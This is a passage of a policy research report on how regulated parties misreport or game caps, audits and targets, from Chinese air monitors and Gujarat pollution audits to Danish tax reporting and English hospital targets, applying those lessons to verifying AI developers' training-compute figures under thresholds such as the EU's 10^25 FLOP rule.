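China's coal power stations had until July 2014 to meet tighter limits on sulphur dioxide. Instruments in their chimneys measure the gas continuously, and the plants report the readings to the authorities. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared these reports with satellite measurements. After the deadline, reported concentrations fell by 13.9%. The satellite readings fell too, but on average only about half as much.

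A satellite measures all the sulphur dioxide in the air above an area, including what comes from steelworks and household stoves. If a power station produced half of the gas in its area and other emissions stayed the same, a real 13.9% cut at the chimney would lower the satellite reading by about 7%. A ratio of one half is therefore roughly what one might see if every plant had reported accurately, or if plants with a larger share of local emissions had exaggerated, so it does not show that half of the reported cut was invented.

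Karplus and colleagues found that plants' reported sulphur dioxide emissions agreed less well with independent measurements where the standard had tightened most. Those plants had the largest cuts to make and so the strongest reason to report cuts they hadn't made. This isn't proof of false reporting, because other local sources of sulphur dioxide could also differ between regions, but it fits Becker's model, in which people offend more when they gain more from offending.

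A later study by Tang, Qu and colleagues, *Substantial emission reductions from Chinese power plants*, used data from the same network of chimney instruments to estimate reductions under an even stricter standard. China introduced that standard in 2014, with a limit of 35 milligrams of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre. If the plants under the most pressure had reported readings that were too low, the study's much larger dataset would contain the same bias.

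### Automated monitors in Chinese cities

China's switch to automated air monitoring allowed a more direct test of the "blue-sky day" figures, because local officials had less opportunity to alter the readings before they reached the central government.

In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared the concentration of PM10 particles that each city reported just before its switch with what it reported just after. Cities switched on different days, and the switch itself would not make the air dirtier, so a sudden jump must have come from the reporting. Across 654 such comparisons, reported PM10 rose by 35% at once and stayed higher. A city that had been reporting 100 micrograms per cubic metre would now report 135, so its earlier figures had left out about a quarter of the pollution.

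That discrepancy is bigger than Ghanem and colleagues' estimate for Beijing's blue-sky days implied. The two figures measure different things, and Beijing may not be typical. A study of reports near a cut-off should also generally find a smaller discrepancy, because it detects only the false figures that move a city across the cut-off. If officials also took a fifth off the readings on very dirty days, the number of blue-sky days wouldn't change, and only a better monitor would reveal the false readings.

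Underreporting was worse in poorer cities and in more polluted ones, according to an earlier version of the study by Greenstone and colleagues. Online searches for face masks and air filters increased after monitoring was automated, which suggests that people had been protecting themselves too little because they believed the official figures.

Automation closed this gap, but someone still has to maintain the machines. China assigns its monitoring stations to private firms. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, examines what happens when a city also buys goods or services from companies connected to the firm that runs its monitors. Pollution fell noticeably around the time the city and the firm signed such contracts. The purchases increased under leaders young enough for promotion, but not under those aged 58 or over, who had less to gain. The city could have cleaned its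 air at the same time for other reasons. Even so, an inspector whose sister company sells to the party being inspected is not independent enough to verify a cap.

### American air on days without a monitor

Under the Clean Air Act, many U.S. monitors measure airborne particles only once every six days. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the schedule in advance, so anyone can look up which days a monitor will run.

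Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days in areas where monitoring takes place one day in six. Because the six-day cycle doesn't match the seven-day week, monitored days fall equally often on each day of the week, so ordinary weekly traffic can't explain a difference. The air was significantly worse on unmonitored days. The average difference was small, roughly 1.6%, but it was larger in some places and at times of high pollution, when a city risked breaking the federal standard.

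Zou attributes the pattern to short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days. City governments seem to have played a part, because they issued more air-quality warnings on those days. These warnings ask people to drive less, among other things. In its summary of the work, the American Economic Association notes that the counties with the largest gaps tended to have a lot of wood-product manufacturing and mining.

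The monitor accurately recorded cleaner air that day, so nobody had to falsify a reading, but the sample no longer represented the year. A regulator that announced inspections of AI clusters in advance would run the same risk.

Operators can also choose when a monitor runs. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) developed a statistical test to detect monitors that go out of service when pollution is likely to be high. They applied it to more than 1,300 monitors across the United States and found clusters of suspicious shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas. Most areas had no such cluster, which gives a rough idea of how common this behaviour was nationally.

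### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. The international Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks with approved models hold less capital against safer loans. These banks made their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default. A lower estimate reduced the capital required, so the bank could lend more with the same capital.

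Suppose a bank has lent €1 billion to companies, and 1.5% of them will default in a typical year. With the formula's standard assumptions about maturity and losses, the bank needs about €84 million of capital. If it estimates the default rate at 1%, it needs about €74 million. Understating the risk by half a percentage point cuts the required capital by about an eighth.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, compared banks' estimates of default risk with what happened to the loans. In the working-paper version, they found that the estimates used for regulation understated actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Because many companies failed in the financial crisis, the researchers needed to separate underreporting from bad luck. German banks had moved their loans to the new system gradually, so the researchers could compare them with loans still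 under the old rules during the same years. Banks also underreported more when they had more to gain. They charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they had understated to the regulator, which suggests that their lending staff knew the true risk.

The interest rates are unusually good evidence because the bank had its own money at stake when it set them. An AI developer might leave similar evidence, for example by telling a regulator that a model had modest abilities while charging customers a price they would pay only for a very capable one.

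Regulators corrected the problem slowly and only in part. Basel III, the rules that followed the crisis, kept banks' own models and made the system more complicated. Behn and colleagues argued that simpler and more transparent rules would work better. The final version, agreed in 2017, added a floor: a bank's risk total, calculated with its own models, can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard formula gives. This limits what a bank can gain by understating its risk, but it doesn't make the bank's estimates more honest.

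### CFC-11 and an industry that had stopped on paper

CFC-11 is an ozone-destroying gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, required countries to end its production by 2010. Governments report production to the treaty's secretariat, and from 2006 they reported almost none. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked the gas, but emissions should have declined steadily.

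Scientists can calculate global CFC-11 emissions from measurements of the air, without factory reports, because the gas has no natural source and breaks down at a known, slow rate. With rounded numbers, the atmosphere held 5.5 million tonnes and lost about 100,000 tonnes a year to this breakdown. If the total shrank by only 45,000 tonnes in a year, new emissions must have been 55,000 tonnes. If it shrank by 32,000, they must have been 68,000.

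Montzka and colleagues (2018) found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the amount of the gas in the atmosphere declined only about half as fast after 2012 as before. They estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, or about a quarter. The difference between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which suggested a source in the north, probably in eastern Asia. Unreported production was the most likely explanation. Later in 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese foam companies had told its investigators they used CFC-11, largely because it was cheap.

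Locating the source required monitoring stations closer to it. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby and colleagues (2019) combined measurements from the Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma with computer models of the winds that carried air there. They found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. Nobody could locate the rest, because large parts of the world have no suitable station downwind.

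Emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018–2019* (Montzka and colleagues, 2021) reported a drop of 18,000 tonnes in one year, back to about the 2008–2012 average. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park and colleagues, 2021) found that emissions there had also returned to their earlier level. Park and colleagues also found that two chemicals associated with making CFC-11 had begun to decline one to two years before CFC-11 did. Some production may therefore have stopped before the 2018 paper made the discovery public. Publicity and the inspections that followed probably stopped the rest, but the atmospheric data can't separate their effect from that of earlier causes.

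### Gap size, visibility and correction

| Case | Size of the gap | How hard the quantity is to observe | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| European combustion cars | Road CO2 18–19% above official, 2021–2023 | Easy, from fuel use | New test from 2017 narrowed the gap, which then grew slowly |
| European plug-in hybrids | Road CO2 about six times official, 2024 | Easy, from fuel use | Partial correction in 2025; proposal to delay the next step to 2030 |
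| Volkswagen diesels | Up to 35 times the US nitrogen oxide limit | Moderate, needs equipment on the car | Recalls, fines and prosecutions |
| Chinese coal plants | Satellite decline about half the reported one | Hard, because other sources emit the same gas | No known correction of the reports |
| Chinese cities | Reported PM10 up 35% after automation | Moderate, needs a trustworthy monitor | Automation closed the gap |
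| American monitoring days | Air about 1.6% worse on unmonitored days | Moderate, by satellite | No known correction of the schedule |
| German banks | Defaults 0.5 to 1 point above estimates | Hard, needs years of loan records | Models kept, with a later floor |
| CFC-11 | About 13,000 extra tonnes a year, against almost no reported production | Easy in total, hard to locate | Emissions back to their earlier level by 2019 |

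The gaps between reported and measured figures aren't all on the same scale, so a gap of one percentage point isn't necessarily trivial beside a factor of six. If the true default rate is 2%, a bank that reports 1% has left out half the risk.

The size of a gap has had little to do with whether anyone corrected it. Plug-in hybrids have the largest known gap among the ongoing cases, measured from millions of meter readings, and the EU may now wait until 2030 to correct it. CFC-11 production ended within about a year of being detected. The difference seems to depend on who would lose from a correction. Nobody could openly defend making CFC-11, and the foam companies mattered little to China's economy. Carmakers were following a lawful formula. They employ many people and would have to sell more battery cars or pay fines if the formula changed. AI developers would be more like the carmakers,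 since they are large, lawful and important to their governments.

Proof of intent also seems to help enforcement. Volkswagen was punished after investigators found software that had no innocent purpose. No one has broken a rule in the plug-in case, so the only remedy is to change the rule.

Even successful corrections were slow. Unexplained CFC-11 emissions took six or seven years to return to normal, and the gap between reported and measured figures for European cars grew for about 15 years before a new test began. If methods improve 3× a year, the compute cap in the earlier example would delay a dangerous model by about 3.3 years. If misreported compute took as long to find and correct as the CFC-11 emissions did, the misreporting would last longer than that delay.

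Training compute, like fuel, is a physical total, although it is less clear whether outsiders can verify a real developer's figure. The danger from a model is more like a bank's default risk, because the developer estimates it and events may contradict the estimate only after the harm is done. A cap on compute is therefore easier to check than a cap on danger. But even though European regulators could measure a plug-in hybrid's tailpipe emissions exactly in the laboratory, the car's rating was still wrong because it depended on an assumption about how people would drive and charge it. A compute total that relied on assumed utilisation could be wrong in the same way.

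### The gaps nobody can measure

All of these cases come from fields where someone had a second source to check reports against. CFC-11 is especially easy to detect because it stays in the air for about 50 years, nothing in nature produces it, and a worldwide network was already measuring it. A banned chemical that broke down in a week could have gone unnoticed. The known gaps between reported and measured figures therefore aren't a random sample, and their average can't predict how often firms under a new cap would misreport.

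Published gaps between reported and measured figures could be biased in either direction. They are probably larger than the gaps in similar fields that nobody has studied, because researchers look where they already suspect something and a study that finds accurate reports attracts less attention. But firms have the most reason to misstate a figure when no one can check it, so gaps in unmeasured quantities may be larger still. Studies that test a whole population, as Mu and colleagues did with American monitors, avoid the first bias, as does an Indian trial that randomly assigned pollution auditors to factories. Both still needed something to measure, so the second bias remains.

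A clean record under a compute cap would therefore be limited evidence of compliance. Chinese cities reported their air quality for years before monitoring was automated, and for most of that time no one had measured the 35% error in their figures.

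## Trials and before-and-after studies of caps, audits and targets

A randomised trial can show how a rule changes what firms do, whereas checking a firm's report against an independent measurement shows only how wrong the report was. Researchers randomly choose which firms come under the new rule, so those firms and the rest should be alike on average in everything else, and a later difference between them is probably due to the rule. No such trial on AI developers is known. The most relevant trials took place in factories in western India, where overlapping teams of economists tested an audit reform and later an emissions cap.

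### Auditors who no longer depend on the factory

In Gujarat, India, factories that could pollute heavily must hire an outside firm to audit them every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the factory's air and water pollution, and sends the results to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board can strike off an auditor who files false figures and close a factory that breaks its limits. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when doing one properly at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the readings.

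*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial that enrolled all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and put about half of them under a new audit system for two years. The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

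Near the end of the trial, the engineers also repeated readings at factories under the old system. The shares below are calculated from the study's estimates and cover all the pollutants it measured.

| | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% |
| New system | 67% | 62% |

Under the old system, about 29% of all readings were false passes, or roughly two-thirds of the readings that should have failed. Auditors tended to choose figures just inside the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the change.

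Pollution also fell, but less sharply. A survey about six months after the last audits found it 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories with the new system. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. Most of the fall was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. One common measure of water pollution, the oxygen that waste uses up as it decays, averaged 191 milligrams per litre in the back-checks at some factories, with a standard deviation of 203 and a limit of 30. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations would lower that average by about a third, to 130 milligrams, which is still more than four times the limit.

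The reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points in the final survey, a rise small enough to be chance. The board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore mattered most to the factories most likely to face these penalties. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group also influence the estimated reduction, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the researchers cap the highest readings.

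Reported compliance was 18 points lower under the new system, but pollution was lower too. An official who saw only the auditors' reports would have concluded that the reform had failed. A government that introduces better measurement of AI developers should likewise expect more reported violations at first, and would be wrong to take them as a sign of worse conduct.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors if the trial had lasted longer.

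### A cap backed by a meter and a fine

*Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a trial of a mandated cap. The study covered 318 large coal-burning plants around Surat, in Gujarat. Each had to install a device in its chimney that continuously measured the mass of particles coming out. The researchers randomly placed 162 plants under a cap. The other 156 stayed under the old rule, which limits the concentration of particles in the smoke and relies on occasional inspections.

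The cap applied to the group's combined emissions. Plants received 80% of the permits free and could buy the rest at auction, and each permit allowed one kilogram of particles. At the end of each period of four to six weeks, a plant had to hold enough permits to cover what its meter had recorded. If it had too few, the board took 200 rupees from its deposit for each missing kilogram. Permits sold for 5 to 16 rupees. In Becker's model, even at the highest price, a plant would gain by going without permits only if it thought the chance of a fine was below about 8%.

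Plants held enough permits 99% of the time. Before the trial, only 66% of the same plants had met the old concentration limit, though the two figures measure compliance with different rules. Comparing emissions between the two groups gives better evidence, because both had the same meters. Greenstone and colleagues put the reduction at 20% to 30%, but their individual estimates convert to cuts of about 16% to 27%, depending on how they fill in hours with no meter data.

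In an earlier trial, the team tested the meters without a cap and found no effect on pollution. Indian law allowed penalties only on the basis of samples that an inspector had taken in person, so a plant had little to fear from a high meter reading. Plants changed their conduct only when the board could act on the information and did. In the first period, one plant emitted 4,716 kilograms with permits for 1,456. The board closed it for two weeks, and it paid 652,000 rupees, or 200 rupees for each of the 3,260 kilograms not covered by permits.

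When a meter stopped reporting, the board assumed high emissions for the missing hours, and higher ones as the gaps grew, so a plant couldn't save permits by unplugging its meter. But the rule could be too harsh. After a pandemic lockdown, 37 plants complained that the board was charging them for emissions while they were closed, and the board gave them extra permits. Without those permits, the compliance rate would have been 97%.

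The emissions result calls for some caution because the same meter readings determined the fines and measured the trial's success. Plants under the cap had more reason to tamper with their meters than the other plants did, and successful tampering would look like a reduction in emissions.

Obeying the cap also cost plants little. Most already had filters and other cleaning equipment, and they seem to have cut emissions by running it more, since they didn't spend more on new equipment. A typical plant under the cap emitted about a tonne a month, and permits for all its monthly emissions would have cost roughly $150 at 11 rupees each. The average plant in the comparison group spent about $350,000 a year on electricity. The developer in the earlier example stood to lose $500 million by obeying, so the Surat result is better evidence of how to enforce a cap than of whether a developer would accept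 a costly one.

The board guessed at the first cap, setting it at 280 tonnes a month. It saw from the meters and the low permit prices that this was too generous, and had cut the cap to 170 by the fourth period. Soviet managers would have deliberately underperformed to avoid such a cut. Each Surat plant made up too little of the total to gain from doing this, but if there were only half a dozen AI developers, each would be large enough to gain from it.

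An earlier pollution market in Chile issued permits for the capacity of a plant's boiler, which officials could check, because they couldn't measure its emissions well. A plant that added a filter or burned cleaner fuel therefore got no credit for it. Many plants later switched to natural gas because it had become cheaper, which made boiler capacity an even worse guide to pollution, and the market eventually closed. A cap on the number of chips a developer owns would have the same defect if two developers used the same chips in very different ways.

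*India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter* reports that Gujarat has since started a second emissions market, in Ahmedabad. It also quotes a sceptic who expects such schemes to take years to make an appreciable difference in India.

### Income that somebody else reports

Audits and meters check figures after the regulated party has had a chance to misstate them. The Danish tax system removes much of that chance, because employers report wages, and banks report interest, directly to the tax authority. For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues worked with the authority to measure how much difference this makes. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of over 40,000 taxpayers.

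In the working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat*, people evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that someone else had reported and on 37% of the income that only they reported. Since someone else had reported 95% of all income, the overall rate works out to about 2%. The same people often had both kinds of income, so differences in honesty alone can't explain the gap. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary for general readers, attributes the country's low evasion rate mainly to how hard it is to cheat.

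Audited taxpayers also declared more of their income the next year, apparently because they now thought another audit was more likely. The authority also sent letters to randomly selected taxpayers, warning them of an audit. Kleven and colleagues found that these letters raised declared income too, and that letters stating a higher chance of an audit raised it more. This is good evidence for Becker's prediction about the probability of detection, at least among individuals. But higher tax rates increased evasion less than they increased legal tax avoidance. Third-party reports make the declared figure accurate, but they don't prevent people from rearranging their affairs to reduce it.

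### Obeying the number and missing the aim

Electronic monitoring made the limit on American truck drivers' hours much harder to lie about. Most truckers may drive no more than 11 hours before taking a ten-hour break. For decades they recorded their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. From December 2017 a federal rule required most trucks to have an electronic device that connects to the engine and records when the truck is moving. In April 2018 roadside inspectors began ordering drivers off the road if they didn't have the device.

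Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) studied the results in *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring*, using federal inspection and crash records. The deadline changed little for the largest trucking companies, most of which had installed the devices years before. The researchers could therefore compare them with small companies and drivers who owned their own trucks. Violations of the hours limit fell substantially at small companies. Crashes, which the rule was meant to prevent, did not fall, and inspectors caught more drivers speeding and driving in other unsafe ways.

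The most likely reason is that truckers usually earn money by the mile. A driver who used to cover 600 miles in 12 hours but record only 11 averaged 50 miles per hour. To cover the same distance in 11 hours, the driver has to average almost 55. The device records hours but not speed, so the obvious way to make up the lost hour is to drive faster. Drivers could also record some trips as personal use, which doesn't count towards the limit, and trucks with engines from before 2000 were exempt.

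The crash result is less certain than the hours result. Serious crashes are rare, so their numbers vary a lot by chance, and 2018 was a busy year for American freight. The devices may have prevented some crashes caused by tired drivers while faster driving caused others. But a regulator who looked only at the logs would have concluded that the devices were clearly working.

Norway's quota for company boards is an even purer case, because lying was practically impossible. A law passed in late 2003 required public limited companies to have at least 40% of each sex on their boards. The requirement was voluntary at first, and few companies met it. The government then made it compulsory, with the dissolution of the company as the final penalty, and by 2008 every company under the law complied. The names of directors are in a public register, so this was a real change. The women who joined the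 boards were also better qualified than the women who had served on them before the law, according to Bertrand, Black and colleagues (2019) in *Breaking the Glass Ceiling?*

Bertrand and colleagues found little benefit beyond the boardroom. Other women at the same companies did not clearly gain, nor did highly qualified women who had not joined a board, and the number of women studying business did not change. The law succeeded if its purpose was to put more women on boards, but seven years later there was little sign that the new directors had opened up careers for other women. There is a similar disagreement over whether a compute cap limits operations or what those operations achieve.

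Public companies could also avoid the quota by becoming private limited companies, which it did not cover, unless they wanted to stay on the stock exchange. Full compliance in 2008 therefore describes only the companies that remained public. Ahern and Dittmar (2012) reported in *The Changing of the Boards* that Norway had less than 70% as many public limited companies in 2009 as in 2001, while the number of private ones had grown by over 30%. The quota was not the only cause, since other legal changes in those years also made the public form less necessary for some financial firms.

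### A target that hospitals gamed, with patients better off

England's limit on emergency department waits had the opposite outcome from the trucking rule. Hospitals gamed the figures, but the limit partly achieved its aim. In the early 2000s the government told hospitals to admit, transfer or send home nearly all emergency patients within four hours of arrival. It published hospitals' results, and managers who missed their targets could lose their jobs.

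*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) collects evidence that hospitals gamed a four-hour target for emergency departments. Some brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations while the government was measuring their performance. Others kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the four hours began only when a patient came in. The official figures also overstated performance. In 2004–05 they showed that 96% of patients left the department within four hours, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, so some of the improvement was real.

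Ambulance services had a separate target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood report that about a third of services had altered recorded response times to bring them under eight minutes. Services also differed in which calls they classed as life-threatening, and the share in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, first published as a working paper in 2018, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye studied what happened to the patients themselves. Hospital records showed a large spike in patients leaving the emergency department just before four hours. Gruber and colleagues used a form of the bunching method to estimate how long these patients would have waited without the target. They compared deaths among all the patients whose waits the target could have changed with the number expected if death rates varied smoothly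 with waiting time. Including the whole group matters because the target moved some patients across the four-hour line.

Researchers estimated that the target shortened the affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and lowered their death rate over the following month by about 14%. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more patients to the hospital, some probably just to end the measured wait. The researchers think the shorter waits prevented the deaths, because the fall in deaths tracked the cuts in waiting more closely than the extra admissions.

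The 14% figure is less certain than a result from a randomised trial because it depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the target. But the death data come from official registers, so hospitals could not improve the figure by changing the times they recorded. Judging a limit by the amount of gaming it produces can mislead, because a department can falsify some of its times, hold some patients outside, and still treat many others sooner.

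### What separated real changes from better figures

Some features of these rules recur where conduct changed in the intended way, and are missing where it did not.

| Conduct was more likely to change when | Cases that support this |
|---|---|
| Someone without a stake in the result took or repeated the readings | Back-checks in Gujarat; employers' reports in Denmark |
| The regulated firm neither chose nor paid the auditor | Gujarat |
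| Readings were continuous or came without warning | Surat; extra staff during the measurement period in England is the opposite case |
| A bad reading brought a quick and predictable penalty | Surat, where meters without penalties had no effect |
| Obeying was cheap compared with the penalty | Surat |
| The rule counted something close to its aim | Kilograms of particles in Surat; driving hours and board seats are the opposite cases |
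| It was hard to leave the rule's scope | Norway is the opposite case |

Only the comparison between meters with and without a cap comes close to testing one of these conditions directly, and the cap also changed what plants had to do. The evidence for the others comes from comparisons of rules that differed in many ways, or from the Gujarat package. The conditions also vary widely in how well they apply to AI developers.

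Third-party reporting looks promising for compute, because a developer usually buys its chips from one company, rents or builds data centres that need a grid connection, and often uses another company's cloud. These suppliers could report to a regulator much as Danish employers do. But Google designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, so it would be reporting on itself for some of its work. Denmark's 95% coverage would also be too low. If a developer had a million H100s and outsiders reported on 95% of them, the other 50,000 could perform 10^25 operations in about six days at 40% utilisation.

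Separating auditors from the companies that pay them is easy to legislate, and the cost would be trivial for a large developer. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because few firms could audit a training run and all of them might hope to sell other services to the same handful of developers. China's private monitoring firms had a similar conflict of interest with the cities they measured. In the first year of the Gujarat trial, 42 audit firms were at work, so an auditor who annoyed one factory had plenty of other customers. But with so few AI developers, a regulator could repeat every reading instead of a fifth of them.

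Frequent readings matter more for AI than for factories because a training run can be over in a month. If inspectors visited on three random days a year, the chance of at least one visit during a particular 30-day run would be about 23%. With 12 visits, it would be about 64%. In the earlier example, a risk-neutral developer lies whenever the chance of detection is below 42%, so visits as rare as Gujarat's would not deter it even if every visit during the run exposed the lie. Continuous logs from the chips would solve this problem if the developer couldn't alter them.

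Surat's rule for missing data would suit such logs well. If the cluster of 10,000 H100s from the first example trained for 25 days at 40% utilisation, the run would take 8.6 × 10^24 operations, which is under a cap of 10^25. If the logs for five of those days went missing and the regulator assumed that the chips had run at full speed on those days, the total would be 1.12 × 10^25, which is over the cap. The developer would therefore have a reason to keep complete logs.

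It is more doubtful that a regulator could impose a predictable penalty on AI developers. The Surat board could close one textile plant for two weeks with little effect outside the city. Closing a leading AI developer would interrupt services that millions of people and much of the government might depend on, and the developer would know this. A deposit paid in advance could help, because the regulator would not need to win a court case before collecting. But the deposit would have to be very large. In Surat, the fine for each kilogram not covered by a permit was at least 12 times what a permit cost. If the hypothetical developer would gain $500 million by breaking the cap, 12 times that gain is $6 billion.

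A cap on training compute is also less directly tied to its aim than a cap on particles is to clean air. A developer can make up for less training with more inference or better data, as a trucker can make up for lost hours by driving faster. Trading permits would also create a problem that it didn't create in Surat, where particles from nearby chimneys mix in the same air and it hardly matters which plant emits them. If ten developers each had permits for 10^25 operations and one bought them all, it could train a single model with 10^26, which a cap on large models is meant to prevent. Such a cap would have to forbid trading between runs, losing the flexibility that helped keep costs low in Surat.

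A large developer would find it harder to leave unnoticed than a small Norwegian company would. Building large data centres abroad takes years, and the United States restricts where advanced chips may go. But a developer could move its training abroad over time, or hand its largest runs to a foreign partner. Norwegian companies could not escape the quota if they wanted to stay on the stock exchange, which suggests tying a cap to something developers need. A rule covering every model sold in the United States would be harder to avoid than one covering only models trained there.

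The small number of developers also makes it nearly impossible to test a cap as the economists tested one in Surat. With six developers, there are 20 ways to choose three for the cap. Even if all three capped developers ended up with less capable models than all three uncapped ones, chance would produce that result one time in 20. The capped developers would also be competing with the uncapped ones, so the trial could change how both groups behaved. A regulator could still draw lots to decide smaller things, such as which data centres get an extra meter, which weeks get a surprise visit, or which auditor checks which run. It could then see whether developers reported differently when they were being checked.

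## How AI developers have responded to compute thresholds and chip export limits

Nobody can repeat the Surat trial on AI developers, but developers already work under compute thresholds, and those in China have worked under US chip export limits since 2022. The thresholds constrain developers little, because a developer that crosses one takes on extra duties but keeps its model. The export limits constrain developers much more and are the closest thing so far to an imposed compute cap.

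### What developers must tell the EU

The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold depends on developers' own estimates. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining the method. If it is below, the provider should keep tracking compute during training and afterwards.

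The estimate may use chip records or the size of the model and its data. It must be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider that reports 7.8 × 10^24 may therefore have used as much as 1.01 × 10^25. In the first section's example, the developer that lied about its utilisation reported 7.8 × 10^24 for a run of 1.04 × 10^25. The true figure was 33% above the reported one, so the lie was only slightly larger than the error the Commission accepts from an honest company. A 30% margin is reasonable for a forecast, but a cap would need a much narrower margin once the run was over.

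The European Commission is stricter about which compute counts. It treats everything a provider does to a model after the main run starts as work on the same model, so the developer that relabelled the last quarter of its run as a separate product would still be over the threshold. Providers must also count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data they later throw away. They may leave out safety testing, failed experiments and, if they distilled the model from a larger one, the larger model's training. The guidelines aren't legally binding, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* says, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

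Outsiders can see little of this. The Commission keeps the information it receives confidential, partly to protect trade secrets. Article 52 of the Act requires it to publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, again subject to trade secrets (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 52*). It isn't clear that the Commission has published one. Even a complete list would leave out models just under the threshold.

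Enforcement has only begun. The Commission gained the power to fine these providers on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set of requests dealt with safety, security and outside testing, and that the Commission hasn't named the recipients. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions. No fine over a compute estimate is publicly known.

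The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data, which the Act requires of every provider of a general-purpose model. This duty is easier to study than compute notification because the summaries are public, so outsiders can see when one is missing and debate whether it was required. They can't see when a compute notification is missing. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, AIAL could not find about a third of the summaries it looked for. One of these was for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, although the company had published a summary for GPT 5.6 Luna. AIAL notes that this could be lawful if Sol is built on Luna.

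### Why nobody has tested for clustering

No known published study has tested whether AI models bunch just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. One obstacle is that there are far too few models for the bunching method. In June 2025, Epoch AI counted just over 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers.

Most of the best-known developers also don't disclose their training compute, though there is no complete count of those that do. OpenAI withheld the figure from its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety, but Meta published one for Llama 3. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that China's DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training methods or compute.

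Epoch AI estimates the compute that developers don't disclose. When a developer has revealed enough, Epoch bases its estimate on the developer's chips and training time, or applies the six-operations rule to the model's size and data. For the most secretive developers, it may have to infer compute by comparing a model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known. Epoch considers even its more confident estimates accurate only to within a factor of about three, which is too imprecise to determine whether a model near a threshold is above or below it.

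Inferring compute from test scores also assumes that a developer gets about as much ability from each operation as other developers do, so it would overestimate the compute used by a company with unusually good methods. If a threshold led developers to use less compute more efficiently, these estimates would tend to miss the change.

Even an accurately measured fall in training compute would be hard to interpret. Epoch estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out a few months earlier. No law required the reduction, and Epoch attributed it to OpenAI getting better returns from post-training a smaller model. If a cap had taken effect that spring, its supporters could easily have credited it with the reduction.

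Thresholds may also have produced little clustering because the leading developers have no reason to train models near them. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, since 10^25 covers many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. A company whose next model needs 10^26 FLOP won't cut its compute by 90% to avoid some testing and paperwork. Smaller companies planning runs of around 10^25 FLOP do have a real choice, but outsiders know the least about them. Developers can arrange their training so that a run stays under a threshold, and Erben and colleagues warn that each new definition of cumulative compute gives developers a reason to design training that technically complies but defeats the rule's purpose.

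### Compliance with SB 53

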